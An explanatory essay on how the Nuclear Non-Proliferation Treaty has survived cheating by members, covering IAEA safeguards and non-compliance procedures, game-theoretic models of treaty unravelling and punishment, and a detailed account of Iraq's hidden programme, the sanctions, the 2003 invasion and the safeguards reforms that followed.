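# How the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Survived Cheating by Individual Members

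## The treaty, its inspectors and what counts as a breach

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Five of its members may keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member has promised never to acquire them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use.

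Several NPT members broke their obligations. Iraq and Libya secretly pursued weapons while they belonged to the treaty, North Korea announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb, and Iran has been in dispute with the inspectors for more than two decades. Almost all the other members stayed in the treaty and did not acquire nuclear weapons. This seems to contradict the common argument that large agreements collapse once somebody cheats, because nobody wants to keep a promise that others are breaking. The same argument comes up in debates about whether states could agree to limit artificial intelligence. Whether the NPT is a counterexample depends partly on what the members promised and who can declare that one of them has broken its promise.

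### The bargain

Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any other state make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or accept help in making them. *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A state that first tested a bomb after that date can join only by promising to have none.

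Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon member to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA and accept safeguards. These are the accounting, inspection and surveillance by which the agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The agreement must take effect within eighteen months of the start of negotiations. A member therefore has obligations in two separate documents, sometimes concluded years apart. Iran, for example, ratified the treaty in 1970 and concluded its safeguards agreement in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Article III also bars all members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will cover the material.

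In return, Article IV confirms members' "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they respect Articles I and II. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium to produce reactor fuel or, carried further, bomb material. A member can therefore go a long way towards a weapon without breaking an explicit rule, if it declares its plants and lets the inspectors in.

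Article VI commits every party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline, and many non-nuclear members think the five have not met this commitment.

Article X is the exit. A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the events. The departing state makes that judgement itself, and nobody has a power under the article to refuse. (The parties also had to decide after twenty-five years whether to prolong the treaty, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.)

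### What the inspectors look for

Safeguards work like a financial audit. Under the IAEA's model agreement for NPT members (INFCIRC/153), the state keeps accounts of all its nuclear material and the agency verifies them. Inspectors count and measure the material, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they have left in place. On routine inspections they may go only to "strategic points" agreed beforehand with the state, according to the agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022). They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, though they may make some routine visits unannounced.

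An audit of declared material alone will not reveal a plant that the state never declared. The agency is also supposed to look for undeclared plants, and the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement in use since 1997, gives it more information and wider access to do so.

The agency judges how much missing material would matter by the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which means uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of that isotope.

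The agency also aims to detect a loss before the material has become a weapon. For each material, it estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn it into finished metal parts. The estimates pessimistically assume that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the non-nuclear components. The agency's timeliness goals are loosely based on these estimates and set how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives figures for these goals.

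| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
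| Uranium below 20 per cent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals apply unless the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared material, in which case it may allow itself more time.

The inspectors aim to notice the theft of plutonium metal within a month, which is longer than the estimated ten days a state would need to turn the metal into weapon parts if it had prepared everything else. This estimate, called the conversion time, does not include assembling the device. The inspectors could also miss a theft altogether. According to the 2001 glossary, they plan checks on the accounts using a detection probability of 90 per cent for the "high" level and 20 per cent for the "low" level, and usually hold the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent or less.

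The quantities are also disputed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to treating the figure as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8. By that measure, a state could divert 7 kilograms, enough for a weapon, and stay below the amount that inspections are designed to detect. Moore estimates that halving the IAEA figure would require inspections about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political fight among the members who would pay for it. The significant quantity is only a planning figure, so a state that diverts a single kilogram has still broken its agreement.

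### From suspicion to the Security Council

A case often begins with what the IAEA calls an "anomaly", such as a refusal of access, an unreported change to a plant, a significant gap in the accounts, or signs that someone has tampered with the agency's equipment. Besides evidence from their own visits, inspectors use satellite images, trade records and information that other governments volunteer, which may include intelligence.

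The agency then asks the state to explain. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes steps for seeking clarification and for taking unresolved concerns to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency's work. If routine visits and the state's explanations are not enough for the agency to do its job, it can seek a special inspection, with access to places or information beyond the usual limits, but it must consult the state first.

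Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding document, governs the formal stage. Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", the agency's chief official, who must pass the report to the Board (English text reprinted in Gesetzblatt der DDR, East Germany's law gazette, 1974). The Board calls on the state to correct any non-compliance "it finds to have occurred", and must report the matter to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The report to the Security Council is the referral. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* lists the procedure as a numbered sequence but points out that the Board can take its own steps one at a time or all together.

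The Board does not have to prove that a state diverted anything. The Arms Control Association's *Defining Noncompliance* identifies paragraph 19 of the model agreement as a separate basis for a finding. Under that paragraph, the Board need only find that the agency "is not able to verify" that no diversion took place, so a state that shuts the inspectors out can't rely on the absence of evidence. The Statute also has a looser provision, Article III.B.4, under which the IAEA notifies the Security Council of any question within the Council's competence.

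Governments vote at each of these points and can delay. The Statute sets no deadline for the referral. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 but did not vote to report that finding and later resolutions to the Council until September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to The Express Tribune (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, and Russia and China voted against.

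Those two votes could not stop the Board, where no state has a veto, but they could block action in the Security Council. The Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, or authorise force, only if none of its five permanent members votes against. Those five are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA's own penalties are milder. It can withdraw technical assistance, ask for the return of materials and suspend a state's privileges as a member. A finding therefore has serious consequences only when the permanent members agree to act on it, or when some of them act outside the Council.

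### Breaking a safeguards agreement and breaking the treaty

The Board judges whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement, but the NPT provides for no court, committee or vote to decide whether a party has violated the treaty itself. Each government decides for itself whether the others have complied.

At the 2026 Review Conference, one of the meetings the parties hold every five years, the US representative called Iran "a prolific Treaty violator". Iran's representative called the refusal of the United States, Britain and France to eliminate their arsenals "a manifest violation of their obligations". The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records both statements. The conference did not rule on either accusation and had no procedure for doing so.

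The two sorts of breach overlap, because Article III obliges members to accept safeguards, and a state that defeats the inspections can hardly be honouring that article. But they don't always occur together. The IAEA's glossary defines non-compliance as a state's violation of its safeguards agreement, with no threshold of seriousness, so an unreported laboratory experiment counts as well as a secret enrichment plant. A state that carelessly fails to declare material can be in non-compliance without having tried to build a bomb, which Article II forbids.

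A state that bought a bomb design, or began machining the non-nuclear parts, could also arguably violate Article II without breaching its safeguards agreement. Safeguards agreements cover nuclear material, while Article II covers making weapons and seeking help to make them. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement even lets a state arrange to suspend safeguards on material while it is used for a military purpose that the treaty permits, such as fuel for a submarine reactor. The IAEA has no mandate to police Articles I and VI, which bind the nuclear-weapon states. Those five states accept inspection only at facilities they have volunteered.

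Even the narrower question of what counts as non-compliance with safeguards has no settled answer. VCDNP (2022), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, attributes part of the disagreement to differences in wording among the governing documents. The IAEA's glossary cannot settle the dispute because, according to its own foreword, it has no legal status. The Board can treat similar conduct differently, and has done so. A non-compliance finding is good evidence that a state hid something, but it is not a ruling that the state broke the NPT, and the lack of a finding does not clear a state.

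### How to tell whether the treaty has survived

The UN counts 191 parties to the NPT, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The other parties have never settled whether that withdrawal took legal effect. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, nor has South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. Membership is the easiest evidence to count but also the weakest, because a state that cheats has good reasons to stay in. It keeps its claim to civilian nuclear trade and avoids the alarm that announcing a withdrawal would cause.

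The number of nuclear-armed states comes closer to measuring whether the treaty achieves its purpose. There are nine: the recognised five, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Only North Korea became nuclear-armed after joining the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. But this count is also incomplete, because it would stay at nine even if many members had collected the material and skills to build a weapon within a few months.

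No single number measures whether inspection and enforcement still work. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Of these, 182 were under the ordinary rules. The others were the five nuclear-weapon states, which have voluntary arrangements, and India, Israel and Pakistan, whose agreements cover only particular items. But inspectors do not always get the access they need. In June 2026 the Board was still calling on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Enforcement is harder to assess. The Board can still muster a majority against a member, as it did in September 2026, but two of the governments that voted no can block any further action by the Security Council.

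## Why one breach is expected to bring down a large agreement

When the Security Council cannot agree, the other NPT members have to decide for themselves how to respond to a state that cheats. A common prediction is that they will start cheating too. This is called unravelling, a chain of defections in which one member's breach leads others to abandon an agreement. The case for expecting it comes mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists developed much of that theory for cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. Cartels and treaties have a similar problem because every member has promised to hold back but could gain by secretly breaking the promise.

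### The unravelling argument

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version with many players, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but everybody is worse off when all defect than when all cooperate. A state might want a bomb and still prefer a world in which no new state has one to a world in which all its neighbours do. If such states chose only once, they would all arm. But states deal with one another for decades, so each can keep its promise for as long as the others keep theirs, which game theorists call reciprocity. If one state cheats, the others then stop holding back.

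*Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane 1985) explains much of the cooperation and conflict between states by how far their interests overlap, how much the future matters to them, and how many of them there are. The number of states matters because reciprocity depends on punishing cheaters. With two states, the victim knows who cheated and can withhold its cooperation from that state alone. In a large group, members may not know who cheated, or whether anybody did. A member that retaliates by breaking the rules itself also hurts the honest members. And since punishment burdens the member that carries it out but benefits everybody, each member would rather leave it to somebody else.

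Retaliation in kind works particularly badly for a nuclear treaty. If a state in the Middle East starts a weapons programme, Argentina can't hurt it by starting its own, which would mainly alarm Brazil.

Members might also defect without meaning to punish anyone. Suppose one state will arm if a neighbour has a bomb, a second will arm if two neighbours do, and so on. A single breach could then lead them all to arm in turn, even though they would have stayed non-nuclear if the first state had complied. Members may also conclude from an unpunished breach that cheating is safe. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue that publicised breaches can also lead members to think cheating is common.

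Experiments give some support to the worry that larger groups cooperate less. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had groups of different sizes play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They held the main payoffs constant, so that cooperation required the same minimum concern for the future in every group. Cooperation still fell as the number of players rose, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others would do.

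### Agreements that break down when nobody has cheated

A mistaken accusation can do as much damage as a real breach. The economists Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this problem in a cartel whose firms sell the same product and agree to restrict their output. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it cannot tell whether a fall in price means that a rival has cheated or that customers are buying less. The firms therefore set a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all abandon the restriction for a fixed time and then resume it.

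Price wars break out in this model even though no firm ever cheats. The firms know that nobody has cheated, because each can work out that the others had no reason to. They still respond to low prices with a price war, because otherwise a firm could overproduce without risking one, and keeping to the agreement would no longer be in its interest.

Green and Porter give an example in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks. A war then starts about once a year, and the cartel functions about 80 per cent of the time. They chose these figures to be close to Porter's estimates for an American railway freight cartel of the 1880s.

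Honest firms suffer because the model assumes that firms can choose only how much to produce and that they all sell at one price, so they have no way to punish only a suspected rival. The punishment is temporary and helps keep the cartel alive, and Green and Porter warn against reading price wars as proof that a cartel is failing. But when the punishment ends, a firm can cut its output again in the eleventh week, whereas a state that has spent ten years building a bomb probably won't give it up.

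Bendor and Mookherjee (1987), in *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action*, applied similar reasoning to groups in general. Members can sustain cooperation by reciprocity alone if they all perfectly monitor how individual choices affect the group's results. Once monitoring is uncertain, reciprocity quickly loses its value, and a central body that rewards and penalises individual members becomes more useful. A later comment, *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*, corrects an error in their mathematics and finds a stronger case for central control, because the central body can detect and replace poor performers. The NPT lacks this extra advantage because it has no procedure for expelling or replacing members.

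### A false-alarm example

Suppose a treaty has 190 members, all of which comply, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance every year of being wrongly found in breach. (This rate is invented. It is lower than the 5 per cent limit on false alarms in nuclear accounting because that limit applies to single statistical checks, while a formal finding requires much further inquiry and a vote.) Suppose also that the members practise collective punishment, so that all of them defect after any finding of a breach.

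The chance that a year passes with no false finding is 0.999 to the power of 190, or about 83 per cent. The agreement therefore has about a 17 per cent chance of collapsing each year and lasts about six years on average. A smaller group with equally accurate inspectors would last much longer on average.

| Members | Chance of a false finding each year | Average time to collapse | Chance of lasting 50 years |
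|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 200 years | 78% |
| 20 | 2% | 50 years | 37% |
| 190 | 17% | 6 years | Under 0.01% |

These figures apply if the errors are independent. If one bad source misled the authorities about several members, the errors would fall in fewer years and the agreement would last longer. Real cheating would make the agreement end sooner.

If the members use targeted punishment, they penalise only the member found in breach, and everyone else keeps complying. Each member then has about a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly punished over fifty years. With 190 members, the authorities would make nine or ten false findings in that time, each harming an innocent state. The agreement would continue, though, because no single error would release the other 189 members from their promises.

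Better inspection could also save the collective rule, but the authorities would have to cut false findings from 0.1 per cent to about 0.007 per cent per member each year to give 190 members an even chance of keeping the agreement for fifty years. A milder collective rule that suspended the agreement for five years after each finding would leave it in force only a little over half the time.

Members could instead wait until several of them appeared to be cheating before they all defected. This would prevent many false alarms but would also weaken the incentive to comply, because a member considering cheating would reason that its own breach was unlikely to tip the total over the threshold. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, prove that when each member's conduct is subject to some independent noise, cooperation under collective incentives like these requires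 patience that rises exponentially with the number of members. They take this to mean that, in practice, large groups cannot cooperate in this way.

Their contrasting case is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-approved cartel of more than 7,000 producers. It monitors each member's sales. A producer who breaks the rules may face a search, a fine, the loss of the syrup and eventually the loss of the farm. The other producers go on selling under the quota. (The federation can also rely on legal action, which is more than the IAEA can do against a government.)

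### How a group can punish one member

In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed how a group can enforce cooperation by punishing whoever breaks the rules. Their main result for three or more players is that, if players care enough about the future, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the worst the others could force on that player.

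The players begin by cooperating. If one deviates, the others hold it to the lowest payoff they can for long enough to cancel its gain. Afterwards, the punishers get slightly more than they otherwise would have, and the deviator does not. A player that refuses to take part in the punishment becomes the next target.

Punishing a member who deviates works only if the group can change that member's payoff without changing everyone else's in the same way. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a three-player game in which all players always receive the same payoff. However patient the players are, they cannot use severe punishment, because anyone who hurts the deviator suffers equally.

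The group must also be able to tell one member's cheating from another's. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, extended the result to players who see only imperfect public signs of each other's actions. Their central condition is that deviations by different players must lead to different probabilities for at least some public results. Suppose that customs officers find centrifuge parts on a ship that called at two ports. If either country was equally likely to have sent them, the discovery shows that somebody cheated but gives no reason to punish one country rather than the other. The signs need not identify the culprit with certainty, as long as they point more towards one suspect than another over time.

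A large group will probably include a few members who would cheat whatever the penalty. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this possibility can destroy cooperation among anonymous players. In a follow-up, they find that cooperation can survive if the group can push defectors' payoffs below the average. If punishing defectors hurts everyone else about as much, the rational members prefer to join the defectors.

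Targeted punishment can go wrong when information is poor. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012) reports an experiment in which players contributed to a common fund over many rounds and could pay to punish one another. Harsher punishments raised average earnings when players saw contributions accurately. When they saw them inaccurately, groups with an ordinary punishment option earned less than groups with none, and groups with a severe option earned about the same as groups with none. *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?* (Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni, 2019) cites earlier findings that people punish the wrong targets more often when information is imperfect. Individuals in these experiments acted on their own suspicions. An agreement that requires investigation before punishment should lead to fewer such mistakes, although it will also slow the response.

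### How large the penalty must be

A penalty deters if the expected loss from it is at least as large as the gain from cheating. Let *g* be the one-time gain, *q* the chance of detection, *c* the loss the penalty causes in every later period, and δ the weight a member gives to the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a loss of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, and the same loss the year after counts as 0.81.

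A loss of *c* in every future period is worth δ*c* + δ²*c* + δ³*c* and so on, which adds up to δ*c*/(1 − δ). The member suffers this loss only if the others detect the breach, so cheating does not pay as long as

*g* ≤ *q*δ*c* / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9, *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the right-hand side is 4.5, so a member will comply if cheating would gain it no more than 4.5 times the yearly penalty. If the chance of detection halves to 0.25, the limit falls to 2.25. A member that stood to gain 3 would have complied before but will now cheat, unless the others raise the yearly penalty by at least a third.

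The formula assumes the penalty never ends. If the members lift it after five years, the limit falls from 4.5 to about 1.8, even with the original chance of detection. The gain is also larger than it may appear, because *g* has to include the value of every later benefit the cheater expects. For a state that wants a bomb, this could mean decades of protection from attack. A bomb might also make other states afraid to maintain the penalty, which would reduce *c*.

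False alarms weaken deterrence under the collective rule. In the example with 190 members, the agreement has a 17 per cent chance of collapsing each year whatever any one member does, so a potential cheater has less future cooperation to lose. If *c* is now the yearly value of the agreement to that member, δ in the formula effectively falls from 0.9 to about 0.74, and the limit falls from 4.5 to about 1.5. Some members who would comply under an accurate system will therefore cheat under an inaccurate one, which makes collapse even more likely. Under targeted punishment, the same error rate leaves the limit at almost 4.5.

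### Who will pay to punish

The threat of a penalty deters potential cheaters only if they expect somebody to impose it. They may doubt that any state will, because a state that imposes sanctions loses trade and diplomatic favours, and military action brings far greater losses.

Fudenberg and Maskin illustrate the difficulty with a two-player game in which the punisher loses 2 in each round while the player being punished receives zero. The threat of further punishment could move a reluctant punisher to act, but whoever had to carry out that threat would also be reluctant, and the penalty would have to be longer still. Such threats eventually fail because players give little weight to losses in the distant future. For larger groups, Fudenberg and Maskin solve the problem by rewarding those who punish.

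The condition for punishing has the same form as the condition for deterrence. Suppose a state loses *k* once by punishing a cheater and gains *r* in every later year, perhaps because fewer of its rivals acquire the bomb. It will punish if *k* ≤ δ*r*/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9, it will accept a loss of up to nine times the yearly benefit. The condition is harder to meet with sanctions, which usually impose a loss every year. If the benefit starts only when the sanctions end, five years of sanctions are worthwhile only if the expected yearly benefit is at least about 0.7 times the yearly loss. For ten years, it must be about 1.9 times the loss. Longer sanctions are therefore harder for the punisher to justify, even though they deter cheaters better.

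In a treaty with 190 members, most states get only a small part of the benefit from punishing a cheater, and they get it whether or not they help. A very powerful state may gain enough to punish a cheater by itself. Coe and Vaynman's model of the NPT relies on a few such states.

Expulsion is another possible penalty, but it also harms the remaining members. In the model in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989), the group would rather not shrink, so it may not carry out a threat to expel someone, though the threat can still sustain cooperation. Expulsion from a nuclear treaty would also release the cheater from inspection.

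### Why the others might stay

Even if the cheater bears the penalty, the other members still have to prefer the agreement to leaving it. The risk of wrongful punishment need not make them leave. In the example, each member's expected loss from a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a permanent penalty is less than 1 per cent of that penalty's yearly size. A member that benefits noticeably from the treaty would accept this.

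The prisoner's dilemma also assumes that every member wants to defect. If a state sees no advantage in having a bomb, its *g* is zero or negative, and it will comply even if nobody punishes violations. Another state's breach will change its decision only if the breach gives it a new reason to want a bomb or makes the treaty less valuable to it. If a state does want a bomb, an unpunished breach may also lower its estimate of *q* or *c*. A breach can therefore tempt a frightened neighbour without affecting a state on another continent.

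According to the theory, a breach stays contained only if members can identify the culprit and penalise it without hurting the rest, some state finds it worthwhile to impose the penalty, and the other members still do better by staying.

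## Iraq: a hidden programme found after a war

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the IAEA for about a decade, even though inspectors visited its main research centre twice a year. It had joined the NPT in 1969, before the treaty took effect, and concluded its safeguards agreement in 1972. At Tuwaitha, the research centre south of Baghdad, the inspectors checked two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) estimates that these took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Baute, who then ran the agency's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that most of the secret work went on in other buildings there.

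### What the inspectors missed

Iraq explored several ways of enriching uranium but put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. It built a plant for this at Tarmiya and planned a duplicate elsewhere. It also worked on centrifuges and bomb design. Iraq did not report nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium to the IAEA, about forty times the agency's significant quantity. It had bought some of this uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted some from its own phosphate ore.

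The inspectors missed all this because their job was to check what Iraq declared. Baute writes that governments seemed convinced NPT members would keep their pledges, so nobody designed the system to catch a state trying to deceive inspectors. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work in Iraq, but the agency had no hard information. What little other governments knew reached the inspectors only in 1991.

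Iraq also secretly irradiated uranium in a reactor that was under safeguards and separated a few grams of plutonium, well under a thousandth of a significant quantity. Its representative later played this down, according to the Board's minutes in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Germany's governor replied that the agency might have exempted such a small amount if Iraq had reported it. Iraq also suggested that the inspectors were at fault for not asking the reactor's staff to record the irradiation.

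According to the website exportcontrols.info, Iraq also began a crash programme after invading Kuwait in August 1990 to make a bomb from its safeguarded highly enriched uranium, which inspectors were regularly counting. Inspectors came only about every six months, and converting irradiated fuel for use in a weapon takes one to three months, so Iraq might have finished between visits.

The chance of detection was therefore so low in the 1980s that even the threat of a severe penalty could hardly have deterred Iraq.

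### The war and Resolutions 687 and 707

The Security Council first punished Iraq for invading Kuwait, banning almost all trade with it in Resolution 661 on 6 August 1990. Early in 1991, a US-led alliance drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in a six-week war. Alliance aircraft also bombed Tuwaitha, where, according to Thorne, every important building took a direct hit.

Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare all its nuclear-weapons-usable material and the related plants, open them to the IAEA, and let the agency destroy or remove them. It also had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, under a separate UN commission, UNSCOM.

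Iraq replied on 18 April that it had nothing to declare. In May, the first inspectors found stripped buildings at Tuwaitha. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to have a transformer factory, they found a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need. Just after they left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. The discs turned out to be magnets for the separation process. A second team tracked the magnets to a military camp, where guards refused to let the team in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment.

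On 7 July, Iraq admitted to a substantial enrichment programme. The IAEA Board found it in non-compliance on 18 July, using a draft that the five permanent members of the Security Council had submitted jointly. Australia's governor called it the first case of its kind in the NPT's history.

The finding, which would normally come before any penalties, came more than eleven months after the sanctions began. In August the Council adopted Resolution 707, which ordered Iraq to stop all nuclear activity except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. According to the Soviet governor, the Council also ruled in that resolution that Iraq had broken the NPT itself, a question that the treaty leaves each government to judge.

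The IAEA gave the job of disarming Iraq to an Action Team, which started with three professional staff. The Council expected the job to take 45 days. In September 1991, inspectors seized papers on bomb development from a building in Baghdad, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for days because they refused to leave the papers behind. By early 1994, according to Baute, no weapon-usable material remained in the country. The team had also destroyed the specialised equipment and buildings, including some whose purpose Iraq still denied.

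Iraq was still concealing documents. It handed over large quantities only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the former head of its weapons programmes and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left the country and seemed likely to reveal them.

### The dispute over the sanctions

The sanctions lasted about nine years longer than the nuclear programme, partly because Resolution 687 also covered Iraq's other weapons. In MERIP's *The Enduring Lessons of the Iraq Sanctions* (2020), the ethicist Joy Gordon describes them as perhaps the worst humanitarian catastrophe ever imposed in the name of global governance. Iraq imported two-thirds of its food, but for the first eight months the Council let none in. It later let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods, which a committee of Council members had to approve. After the mid-1990s, only the United States and Britain blocked or delayed these goods,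 and the United States accounted for at least 90 per cent of the delays. The committee once allowed a water treatment plant but not the generator to run it, on the grounds that a generator could have military uses. In 1997, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan reported that 31 per cent of children under five were malnourished.

The number of children who died under sanctions is disputed. In 1999, a Unicef survey reported that child mortality in central and southern Iraq was more than twice the level of ten years earlier. Unicef's director said that half a million fewer children would have died if the improvements of the 1980s had continued. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compares this survey with three large ones made after 2003. All three put the death rate in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000 births, compared with 131 in the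 Unicef survey. The paper concludes that Saddam Hussein's government, which had supplied the field staff, rigged the Unicef results to get the sanctions lifted.

The three later surveys agree with each other, which makes the half-million figure very hard to defend, but this does not mean the sanctions were harmless. Dyson and Cetorelli accept that the sanctions greatly reduced imports of food and medicine, and suggest that Iraq's rationing system probably limited the damage. The sanctions were targeted in the sense that no other NPT member had to stop complying, but within Iraq they mostly hurt people who had no say in the weapons programme.

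### Invading a state that had already disarmed

The sanctions also gave Iraq little reason to be honest. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that new admissions made the Council unlikely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Iraq's leaders could not count on the punishment ending, whereas in Fudenberg and Maskin's model it does.

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors on 16 December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. According to its own later report, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, it had by then destroyed, removed or made harmless all the physical capabilities of the nuclear programme. Nobody inspected Iraq on the ground for almost four years, and Baute recalls that during that time people took the most pessimistic readings of satellite pictures, defectors' stories and attempted purchases at face value.

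Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that the inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He said they needed more time to finish. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March, claiming that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

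These claims were false. The Iraq Survey Group, which the occupying powers set up to search for the weapons, found nothing to contradict the IAEA's assessment. In 2008, the US Senate Intelligence Committee published a report criticising the case for war. A chronology from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, quotes the committee's chairman as saying the administration had presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted or even nonexistent".

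Scholars disagree about how much the nuclear accusation mattered in the American decision to invade. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, argue that the main motive was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which would make the invasion an enforcement error on a huge scale. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq*, contrasts such explanations with those of a rival school, which holds that the United States invaded to preserve and extend its dominance. In that case, the accusation served more as a justification than as a motive.

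The inspectors were right in 2003. The governments with the power to punish Iraq made this error by preferring their own intelligence, whereas the false alarms in the earlier example came from inspectors. Some of the penalties outlasted Saddam Hussein's government; the Security Council did not lift its restrictions on Iraq's civilian nuclear work until December 2010.

### Repairing the rules

The agency's work in Iraq left it with better sources of information. The discoveries of 1991 showed that tips and photographs from other governments could lead inspectors to the right place. Baute writes that intelligence services became more willing to help once they saw that the agency handled secrets reliably. He also warns that informants can embellish or invent stories, so inspectors have to check what they are told against documents, interviews and physical samples. One of the most useful techniques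 was to wipe surfaces with a cloth and analyse the particles, which can reveal what was done in a building even after the equipment is gone. The agency used its new methods on North Korea in 1992–93.

The Additional Protocol made some of these changes permanent. States that accept it must give the IAEA a fuller declaration of their nuclear activities and wider access. Baute believes that inspectors with these powers would have prevented most of the secret work at Tuwaitha. This is plausible, since they could have asked to see the rest of a site they already knew. Detecting secret work at a place like Tarmiya would have been harder, because inspectors would first have needed a reason to look there.

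A state that plans to cheat can refuse the Additional Protocol. At the end of 2024, 137 states without nuclear weapons had both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, and four had neither. Some governments take years to adopt the protocol. Algeria signed its protocol in 2018, 14 years after the IAEA Board approved it, and the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) gives no date for its entry into force.

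Exporting countries tightened their rules too. Article III requires safeguards only on the material involved in a sale, so a country outside the treaty could import an inspected reactor and run an uninspected one beside it. In April 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporters, agreed to make significant new sales only to non-nuclear-weapon states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, though it allowed for exceptional cases. The group added this condition to its guidelines in 1993, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

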